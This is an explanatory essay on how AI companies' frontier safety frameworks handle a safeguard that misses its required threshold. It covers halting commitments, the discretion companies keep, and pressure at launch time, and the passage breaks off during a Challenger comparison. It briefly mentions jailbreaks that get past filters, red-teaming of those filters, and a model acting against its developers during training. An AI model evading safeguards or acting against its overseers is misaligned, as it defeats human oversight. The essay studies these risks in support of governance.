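# Halting AI deployment when a safeguard falls short of its required threshold: commitments, discretion and decision rules

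## What does it mean for a safeguard to fall short of its required threshold?

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first such document, covers disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, for instance from a biological weapon built with a model's help. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

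Most of these documents center on a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. People who agree on little else can agree on this promise, since anyone who expects dangerous models next year can expect the protections by then, and anyone who thinks such models are far off can expect the company to do little more than run some tests.

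The difficult case comes when the model does have capability X, the company has built protection Y, and Y does not work well enough.

### From a capability result to a decision

The company first tests the model for dangerous abilities. It has already set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, limiting who gets access, or protecting the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

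Once the model reaches the capability threshold, a safeguard threshold applies, which is the minimum effectiveness the safeguard must show. The company then tests the safeguard, often by red teaming, which means asking skilled people to attack it. It uses the results to judge the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Finally, a person or committee decides whether to release the model.

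A shortfall exists when nobody has shown that a required safeguard meets its threshold. This definition puts the burden of proof on the company. A filter is in shortfall if it failed its test, if it passed a test too small to prove much, or if the company has not yet tested it. The Carnegie Endowment primer treats red teaming similarly, with attackers certifying a safeguard as sufficient only if they try to break it and fail.

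Shortfalls are to be expected. Users have long found jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules, and the primer described reliable refusal as an unsolved problem in 2024. A developer can always make a model refuse nearly everything, but the model would then be useless as a product.

### How the two thresholds fit together

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its names for the two measurements from risk management in older industries. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a measurable proxy for how well the mitigations work, such as the number of conversations per month in which users jailbreak the model. The indicators' thresholds are paired, so if the risk indicator reaches its threshold,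 the control indicator must reach the matching one. Capability thresholds are the most important kind of key risk indicator threshold, and "safeguard threshold" is a plainer name for a key control indicator threshold.

A risk tolerance, which is a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed, ties a pair together. Aviation has had one for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For AI, where severity is harder to quantify, Campos and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to a described scenario, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

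Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. In symbols (the original account is verbal), let R(k, c) be the yearly risk from a model with capability k behind safeguards of effectiveness c. R rises with k and falls with c. For a tolerance T and a capability threshold k\*, the safeguard threshold c\* is the smallest c for which R(k\*, c) ≤ T. Safeguards that reach c\* keep a model at k\* within the tolerance but may not do so for a model well beyond k\*, which is a reason to have several tiers of threshold and a safety margin.

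One can also solve for k, the model's capability. Campos and colleagues point out that few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, so in practice developers have to treat c as roughly fixed and can mainly vary capability. On this reading, a shortfall means that the model is too capable for the available safeguards.

Their example, which they label as fictional, concerns cyberattacks. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must secure its weights to level 3 of a published security scale to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. Here 60% is the key risk indicator threshold, level 3 is the key control indicator threshold, and 1% per year is the tolerance.

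All of this depends on R, which developers have to estimate by breaking a disaster into steps and asking experts to put a probability on each. Campos and colleagues concede that such quantitative links remain hard to establish. Developers also usually leave their tolerance unstated. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against criteria drawn from this scheme, and every company got less than 25% on defining its tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider who learns that a filter missed its target still can't tell how much danger the miss adds.

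### An invented case

An imaginary company has a new model and a capability threshold like one that the Carnegie Endowment primer sketches. The model reaches the threshold if its advice would give a college-educated person without deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company cannot run that experiment, so it runs a proxy in which novices attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine. The novices with the model do so much better that the company's biologists can no longer rule out a chance above 10%, so the company treats the threshold as reached.

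Suppose the developer tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of such an attack with the model's help. Its risk model assumes one serious attempt a year, with about a 10% chance of success if there are no safeguards. That risk is a hundred times the tolerance, so the filter between users and the model has to stop at least 99 of every 100 people who make a serious attempt.

The target counts people rather than requests because one person can try many times. If a filter stops 99% of requests, someone who tries twenty rewordings has about an 18% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent.

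Red teams now mount 200 sustained attacks on the filter, and eight succeed. Ignoring sampling error, the filter stops 96% of attackers, short of the required 99%. Under the company's own risk model, the yearly risk is 0.4%, four times what the company said it would tolerate.

That is a shortfall, but it does not fully determine the residual risk. An employee may point out that the company also monitors accounts and bans three out of four people who beat the filter before they learn anything useful. On paper, the risk then drops back to 0.1%. A colleague may add that one serious attempt a year was a guess and the real number is surely lower, though it could as easily be higher. The company might present these points in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

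The argument may be correct, but it comes too late. Campos and colleagues want the control threshold to express the combined effect of all mitigations in one number, which would mean counting the monitors when the company set the 99% threshold, not after the filter missed it. A missed safeguard threshold and an intolerable residual risk are separate findings, and a company that keeps the discretion to decide whether the first implies the second can talk itself into a release.

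### The possible responses

The company's weakest option is to accept the residual risk and release the model with the filter unchanged, perhaps with a written justification.

The developer can also add an interim measure, which is a temporary substitute for the missing safeguard. For example, it might block all questions about virology, including innocent ones, until the filter improves. Students and doctors would lose useful answers in the meantime. The interim measure also needs its own test, because a topic block is another filter and people will attack it too.

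The company could go further and restrict access to laboratories and firms whose identity it has checked. This would reduce the number of possible attackers, but much of the protection would then depend on those checks.

It can also delay release until the filter stops 99 attackers in 100. If the shortfall becomes known after release, for example because somebody publishes a new jailbreak, the strongest response is to withdraw the model.

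Only delaying a model's release, or withdrawing a released model, until a stated condition is met counts as a halt. Without a stated condition, it is either a cancellation or a pause that ends when someone decides they have waited long enough.

This order ranks the options by how much the company gives up, which does not always match how much protection they provide. A blanket block on a topic may reduce the risk more than a customer list that nobody has checked carefully. Developers also have far fewer options for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and no one can recall the copies, so protection depends almost entirely on what the developer decides before release.

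### Stopping release, stopping use, stopping training

A company can stop outsiders from using a model (external deployment), stop its own staff and systems from using it (internal deployment), or stop training it and its successors. Which of these it should do depends on which safeguard falls short.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives a biological example. If the developer cannot prevent users from getting help with bioweapons, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it must secure them as well as it can and build no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. Anthropic's first policy made nearly the same distinction, between *deployment risks*, which come from active use of a model by customers or a malicious employee, and *containment risks*, which come from merely possessing it. The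 Carnegie Endowment primer is stricter than either. Under the primer, a developer that cannot put the protections in place should not even store the model.

In the invented case, the faulty filter is a reason to keep the model from customers, and from staff too unless they work behind some better protection. It is not by itself a reason to stop training, provided the weights are secure. This changes if the fear is that the model itself will act against its developers. Campos and colleagues note that a loss of control could happen during training, and postponing only the launch would do very little to prevent that. Perhaps for this reason, they say that *development* must go on hold when a control threshold is missed, until the controls are sufficient, whereas Stelling and colleagues ask for a commitment to pause "development or deployment".

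At the end of 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both.

### Where the expectation comes from

The idea that a company should stop when its safeguards lag behind is older than most of the frameworks. In its first policy, published on 19 September 2023 with advice from METR (then called ARC Evals), Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures that their capabilities called for. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for the approach, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. METR published its own general account a week after the policy. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*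 lists being prepared to pause if specified mitigations are not in place among its good practices for developers. OpenAI's first framework came in December 2023. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) treats readiness to stall scaling and deployment when protections look insufficient as a defining feature of these policies.

The expectation became industry-wide on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised that, in the most serious cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the danger under the limits they had set,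 according to the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The commitments are voluntary and leave much to the signatories. In the full text, which AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and assesses its own residual risk. The 27 countries that signed a separate statement at the summit agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. They made no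 explicit promise to withdraw a model already in use.

The commitment not to deploy at all applies when mitigations *cannot* keep the risk down. The imaginary company with the 96% filter could fairly say that it is not in that position, because six more weeks of work might get the filter to 99%. But the preceding sentence in the AGORA text is broader, committing signatories to develop and deploy further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". That condition applies to the company now, before the six weeks of work, and the company itself makes the assessment.

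## What have AI companies promised to do when a safeguard falls short?

The Seoul signatories agreed to stop when they could not keep a risk below its limit, and each then had to write a policy to carry this out. What happens to a model whose filter stops 96% of attackers when it should stop 99% depends on the details of each company's policy.

Promises to halt differ in what triggers them. If a company promised to halt whenever a safeguard failed its test, the 96% filter would keep the model off the market. If the company promised to halt only when somebody concluded that the residual risk was too high, the filter's score would just prompt a discussion. A promise like the Seoul one, to halt when no safeguard could be good enough, does not apply while a fix seems possible.

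It also matters whether a company says it "will" halt or only that it "may", because only the first is a promise. Other important details are who judges whether the safeguard is adequate, since that person may also want the product to ship, and what must happen before the halt ends.

### Who has a halting clause

In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the Korean internet company Naver and the Emirati technology group G42. Of these, Amazon, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had conditions for halting development but none for deployment. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had neither.

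METR looked for commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer can put the appropriate mitigations in place. That wording fits a missing safeguard better than one that exists but falls short. A company with a finished filter that performs badly could say that its mitigation is in place, and whether the commitment applies would then depend on whether the filter counts as "appropriate".

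Some of the promises also lack a clear trigger. METR found a halting condition in Naver's framework but no capability thresholds, so something else must trigger Naver's promise. The same is true of NVIDIA's promise to halt development. NVIDIA assigns models to risk categories according to their capabilities, intended use and autonomy.

The count dates from the end of 2025. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The table lists some of the terms in six of the twelve frameworks, as they stood then, alongside METR's findings on halting.

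| Company and framework | What the company does about a dangerous capability | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Releases the model once a governance function finds the safety case adequate | Deployment and development |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | "Will stop development" at the critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk | Deployment and development |
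| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Rates the capability from low to critical, to inform decisions on mitigations and deployment | Deployment and development |
| G42, *Frontier AI Safety Framework* | Applies "substantially enhanced safeguards" | Deployment and development |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | "Will apply appropriate safeguards" | Deployment only |
| Naver, *AI Safety Framework* | Has no capability thresholds | Deployment only |

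Meta firmly commits to stopping, but only if someone has assessed the model as having reached the critical threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated". The second condition is the same loophole as in the Seoul text. Read literally, it would not require a company to stop while it still expects to fix its filter.

Amazon also writes "will", but it promises to add protection. When tests show that a model has crossed a critical capability threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". The team that built the model therefore applies the safeguards, and someone still has to decide whether they are appropriate. G42's phrase "substantially enhanced" raises a similar difficulty, because it compares the new safeguards with the old ones and not with the danger. For example, a filter that improves from 80% to 96% is substantially enhanced but may still be too weak.

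Microsoft rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical using descriptions, which it says offer flexibility while the science is young. For example, a model rates high for weapons of mass destruction if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a scientific or technical education who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon. The rating then informs decisions about mitigations and deployment, which leaves Microsoft more discretion than a threshold that settled them would. xAI's introduction to its framework is looser still, describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

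Google DeepMind's frameworks define *critical capability levels*, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model at such a level, the company must find that the safety case is adequate, so the model is not released if the reviewers are unsure or have not finished. By contrast, Meta's sentence on critical risk allows work to continue until someone finds that the risk cannot be mitigated, even if people are unsure whether it can be. Google DeepMind's version has two weaknesses. The judge is part of the company, and the standard is loose, since "adequate" could mean 99% or 96%.

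### Which of OpenAI's rules are current

OpenAI has published its process in more detail than most companies have, and has said that it is replacing that process.

The main document is version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It contains the company's own rules for disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI followed it with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The newer framework extends to much smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI announced the newer framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

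Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the text, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September about its model Astra, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 update. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was "working on a framework" to codify the use of safety cases in training. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an update to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, but no Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's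 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's life and adds to the published rules without obviously replacing them.

Version 2 therefore appears to be the latest full statement of what OpenAI has promised. The next table breaks the main clauses down.

| Clause | Trigger | Words used | Who judges | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
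| Preparedness Framework, High capability | The model reaches the High threshold | It "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment | An advisory group recommends, leadership decides | A finding that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Preparedness Framework, Critical capability | The model reaches the Critical threshold | "Halt further development" | Leadership, with the group's advice | OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
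| Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected | OpenAI "will" check the evidence and review the safeguards | The general process above | OpenAI promises a review, not a halt |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk exceeds acceptable levels | The model "is not deployed" | The decision-makers of the Preparedness Framework | Further mitigations that sufficiently minimize the risk |
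| Post of 18 November 2026 | The model is to move to its next stage | OpenAI is "requiring a safety review" | OpenAI, whose advisory group "may" be involved | A finding that the combined protections are sufficient |

### How a failed test moves through OpenAI's process

Suppose a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry, meaning it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Under version 2, OpenAI first lists the plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with the model. It then picks safeguards against each, and for each safeguard it chooses a way to measure it and an *efficacy threshold*, which is OpenAI's term for a safeguard threshold. If the invented company followed the same steps, it would have its 99% threshold in writing.

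OpenAI's staff then put the results into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. If the group is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it can recommend release. If it is unsure, it can request further tests. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend better ones or different conditions of release, such as limiting it to a narrower set of customers.

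Missing an efficacy threshold does not by itself decide the outcome of this process. The group weighs the safeguards' measured effectiveness along with the model's capability, the threat model, and the risk that other companies' models already create. It could therefore recommend release even if the report showed 96% effectiveness against a 99% target, if it believed that the company's account monitors compensated for the shortfall.

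OpenAI's framework allows for that argument. The company can claim *robustness* (malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model), *usage monitoring* (it catches them before they have done an unacceptable amount of harm) or *trust-based access* (the people who have the model will not misuse it in this way). OpenAI has to close every plausible known route to severe harm, but one of these claims may be enough to close a given route. A company using this approach counts its monitors from the beginning, as Campos and colleagues recommend, but does not combine the monitors and the filter into a single number that could miss a required threshold.

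Before version 2, OpenAI had something closer to such a number. It reran its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on and could compare the resulting score with the capability threshold. In version 2, the company called this approach flawed and began assessing each safeguard separately. OpenAI is probably right about the flaw, since a model that refuses a test question may well answer a reworded one, but the change replaced a score with a judgment.

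AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made roughly this complaint when version 2 came out. It judged the new structure more sensible than the old one, but said the sections on safeguards generally stated no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems a fair criticism of the published text. An appendix lists ways to measure safeguards, such as the success of red teams with given resources, the results of public jailbreak bounties, and the time OpenAI needs to patch a new jailbreak. It attaches no figures to these measures, and OpenAI warns that they are not a definitive list of what it will apply to a given launch. The company may well set demanding efficacy thresholds internally, but outsiders who have only the framework can't check whether a model met them.

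The advisory group must also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. This rule is sensible when a small fix would be enough. When a safeguard falls short, though, it favors an interim measure over a halt wherever someone can argue that the interim measure would work.

### Who accepts the risk that remains

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including "accepting any residual risks". Leadership can act without the group's participation, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

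On a narrow reading, the word "accepting" gives leadership very little power. Some risk always remains even with good safeguards, and someone senior should take responsibility for it. A wider reading would let leadership release a model that the advisory group considers badly protected.

Early in the framework, OpenAI writes that it does not deploy High models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized", which counts against the wider reading. But leadership may also reject the advisory group's recommendations, so it has the final say on both whether the risk is sufficiently minimized and whether to release the model. It could therefore reject a finding that the risk is too high, declare the risk sufficiently minimized and release the model without breaking the promise as leadership understands it.

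This person is subject to several checks. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendations, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations. OpenAI also says it will publish its reasoning for major releases, redacted where necessary. But OpenAI does not require any of these checks to happen before a release, so they may happen only after customers have the model.

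In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, in which it trains and tests models in isolated environments; internal deployment; and external deployment. At least on paper, a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI thus puts the burden on the people who want to go ahead.

According to the post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within the framework's scope. The change may reflect a weaker requirement, imprecise drafting, or a process in which reviews happen at many more points and only the harder cases reach the group. The difference matters for a company deciding what to do about a 96% filter, because the group is the only body in the process whose stated job is to judge whether the safeguards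 are good enough.

OpenAI also says in the post that it uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. At each stage it considers whether the combined protections suffice for what the model can do and the access it has. This is good engineering, but it makes a halt less likely after any one failed test, because whoever wants to release the model can always point to another layer. To test that argument, OpenAI would need to know how the layers fail together. For example, account monitors add little to a filter if the trick that gets past the filter also hides the conversation from the monitors.

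### The clause in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's most straightforward clause on halting deployment is in the document it wrote for regulators. OpenAI says there that if the residual risks exceed acceptable levels, the model "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that sufficiently minimize the risk.

The phrase "is not deployed" could describe a habit or state a rule, and it leaves out who does the deploying. Yet the clause may bind OpenAI more tightly than the "must" in the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI has designated this document as its framework under California's Senate Bill 53. That law, which METR excerpts, requires large developers to write, publish and *comply with* a framework.

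OpenAI gives no figure for the acceptable level. It considers the scale and probability of the harm, reviews a set of risk tiers and adds "appropriate safety margins". The tiers describe capabilities, so they show how dangerous a model is without safeguards but not how good the safeguards have to be. For instance, in the second of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the model can give novices the kind of help that marks the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

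Under the clause, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it may deploy one whose residual risk falls within them. The clause also doesn't cover cases where nobody knows which is true, which will often happen, especially when a safeguard has passed only a small test. For capabilities, OpenAI says it has erred on the side of caution by treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It gives no matching rule for safeguards. Still, OpenAI seems to need a positive finding that the risks are acceptable before it may deploy, since it also undertakes to document why they are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. On this reading, OpenAI could not deploy a model that depends on an untested filter.

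The clause will rarely have an effect before release when the risk is harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. OpenAI thinks this risk should be handled more through measures like monitoring after release than through model evaluations before it, so there may be no test result to fall short on when the company decides to launch.

### What "halt" means at the Critical threshold

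OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model at this threshold could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In biology, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

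To end the halt, OpenAI only has to *specify* the safeguards, which it could do in a document. A separate requirement covers whether they work, since Critical systems must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize the risk during development. But leadership again judges what is sufficient.

In April 2025, OpenAI had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. In the post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, apparently without having updated the framework. A section of the same post explains the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI was explaining the standard to the public when it already had a model that had to meet it.

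OpenAI has since proposed a stricter condition for the whole industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers should go beyond successive capability thresholds only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Demonstrating this takes more than specifying safeguards, and a definition of shortfall based on the burden of proof requires such a demonstration. OpenAI proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on how well people can monitor a model, and it concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. The proposal concerns shared standards and does not change the company's rules for its own releases.

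### When the shortfall appears after release

A safeguard that passed its test can later fail because somebody finds a new jailbreak. The promises for this situation are weaker. OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. In urgent cases, the Safety Advisory Group can fast-track a report, and its chair should coordinate with leadership for "immediate reaction as needed".

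OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a parallel provision for models covered by the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, it completes a new risk assessment and updates its report on the model as appropriate. It also maintains teams that investigate incidents and, if necessary, act to contain them.

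OpenAI could withdraw a model under any of these provisions, but neither document commits it to doing so or specifies a test result that would require it. The provisions are therefore more lenient towards a model already in use than towards a new one with the same defect. Someone must find a new model's safeguards sufficient before OpenAI releases it, while a released model stays available during the review unless someone decides otherwise. If anything, the released model should face the stricter rule, because attackers can already use it.

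### How firm are the promises?

METR recorded whether a clause was there. Stelling and colleagues tried to grade what the companies had written, and the results look much worse.

Their study, for the nonprofit SaferAI, applies 65 weighted criteria to each of twelve frameworks. For each criterion, they give a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyze, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

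Stelling and colleagues discuss the promise to pause under risk analysis and evaluation, alongside risk tolerances and the paired thresholds for capabilities and safeguards. Of all the areas in the study, this one had the fewest good practices to copy. A composite of the best practices scored only 39%, compared with 75% for governance, and the median company scored 17%. These figures cover much more than halting, so they don't measure the halting clauses alone. They do indicate that the provisions around those clauses are weak, which matters because a promise to pause if safeguards are "insufficient" means little until somebody has defined "insufficient".

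Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Companies also tend to promise that they will develop mitigations without yet saying which ones. The researchers accept that this may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but object that it makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

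One test of the firmer clauses is whether an outsider who knows the company's framework and the filter's result, 96% against a target of 99%, could predict what the company will do next. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company might do more testing, give fewer customers access, delay the release, or go ahead and cite the monitors as justification. At Google DeepMind, the next step depends on whether a governance function finds the safety case adequate. Under Meta's sentence on critical risk, it depends on whether someone decides that the filter is beyond repair. The verbs in these texts are mostly good, and changing "may" to "will" would help the outsider much less than adding a number and naming a judge.

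The companies scored especially low on who would do the judging. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for documenting a similar position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning something close to it. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues note that in other dangerous industries, risk executives and internal auditors help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

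Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgment and that a company's documents may not reflect what it does. A company might halt at the first bad result even if its clause is vague, or find a way around a strict one. The researchers also caution that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, so even a high score would not show that a company's safeguards work. The benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The median score of 18% compares companies' commitments with that benchmark and does not estimate how likely a company is to halt deployment.

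This is why the two studies do not conflict. Nine of the twelve frameworks can contain a condition for halting deployment while most of them score poorly as tools for holding companies accountable. METR counts xAI among the nine, for instance, although xAI introduces its framework with the words "may utilize". METR's count is the better guide to whether the industry accepts the idea of halting, which it largely did at the end of 2025. The scores are more useful to someone who wants to rely on the promise.

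To rely on a promise, outsiders also need it to stay the same. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They note that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them. OpenAI does better, as it published a list of changes with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and undertakes to publish any material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. But the 30 days run from the update, so OpenAI could relax a clause, release a model that the old wording would have blocked, and explain the change publicly almost a month later.

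## Why is discretion at the moment of decision a concern?

Suppose a filter stops 96% of attackers instead of the required 99%. If the company has not settled its response in advance, whoever decides what happens next has discretion, the freedom to choose after seeing the result. Discretion can be useful because the decision-maker may know much that nobody knew when the company wrote its framework. But the choice comes when a halt is most expensive, and it often falls to people who badly want the launch to go ahead.

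### Where discretion enters

The company first has to decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold. The imaginary company's biologists had to say whether they could still rule out a chance above 10%, and few real frameworks are even that precise. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks, and eight scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. When a framework uses a phrase like "meaningful uplift", the company has to decide how much help is meaningful.

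The company then has to decide whether the safeguard is adequate. No company in the study had published a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Meta, for example, committed to reducing risk to "moderate levels" but did not define that term.

Even if everyone agrees that the filter has failed, somebody can accept the residual risk. OpenAI's leadership can do this. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the "ultimate determination".

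Finally, the company can amend the rule. In February 2025 xAI wrote what it "would" do, but by August it wrote "may" throughout. Google DeepMind used to say that it "will" update its safety cases through red teaming and revised threat models, and now says that it "may" update them if it deems this necessary. Such changes can be honest corrections, though they look worse shortly before a launch.

A company that wants to release a model needs only one of these four openings. If each independently gives a one-in-five chance that someone will persuade the company to approve a bad release, the overall chance is 59%. Setting a strict threshold for the filter, but changing nothing else, lowers it only to 49%.

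### Why the pressure peaks when the result arrives

Cancelling a model before training starts saves its whole cost. By the time a red team reports on the model's filter, the company has paid for the training and may have given customers a release date. A sensible decision-maker ignores the money already spent, because it can't be recovered, and compares only future costs and benefits. Since most of the costs are in the past and most of the revenue is still to come, the same model with the same weak filter looks more worth releasing than it would have a year earlier. A rival may also be close to launching, which makes each week of delay seem more expensive.

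The reviewer usually works for the people who want to launch, and can produce a biased result without lying. If a safeguard fails its test, somebody asks whether the attackers were too skilled or the scoring was too harsh, and some of these objections will be valid. Nobody checks a pass for similar errors, so the company corrects the errors that block launches and leaves the ones that permit them.

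Vague standards make it easier to deploy a system despite a shortfall. The imaginary company's 96% filter leaves four times the risk the company said it would tolerate. If its framework required only that the risk be "acceptable", the company could meet the standard by deciding to accept that risk. Similarly, xAI says it may shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it could avoid a shutdown by justifying the risks.

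Outsiders cannot check a vague promise, so a company also faces few consequences for breaking it. Most companies do write down their procedures. Ten of the twelve in the study scored at least 50% for their protocols for deciding whether to go ahead with development and deployment, the strongest part of their decision-making. But no company scored above 50% for a policy of halting when a control threshold is missed, and eight scored 25% or less. An outsider might be able to check that the right people met, but not that they reached the decision the company had promised.

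### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the previous night's argument about whether to launch, largely in the participants' words.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stop the rings from sealing in time. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past the primary seals. On a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center the evening before the launch, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below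 53°F.

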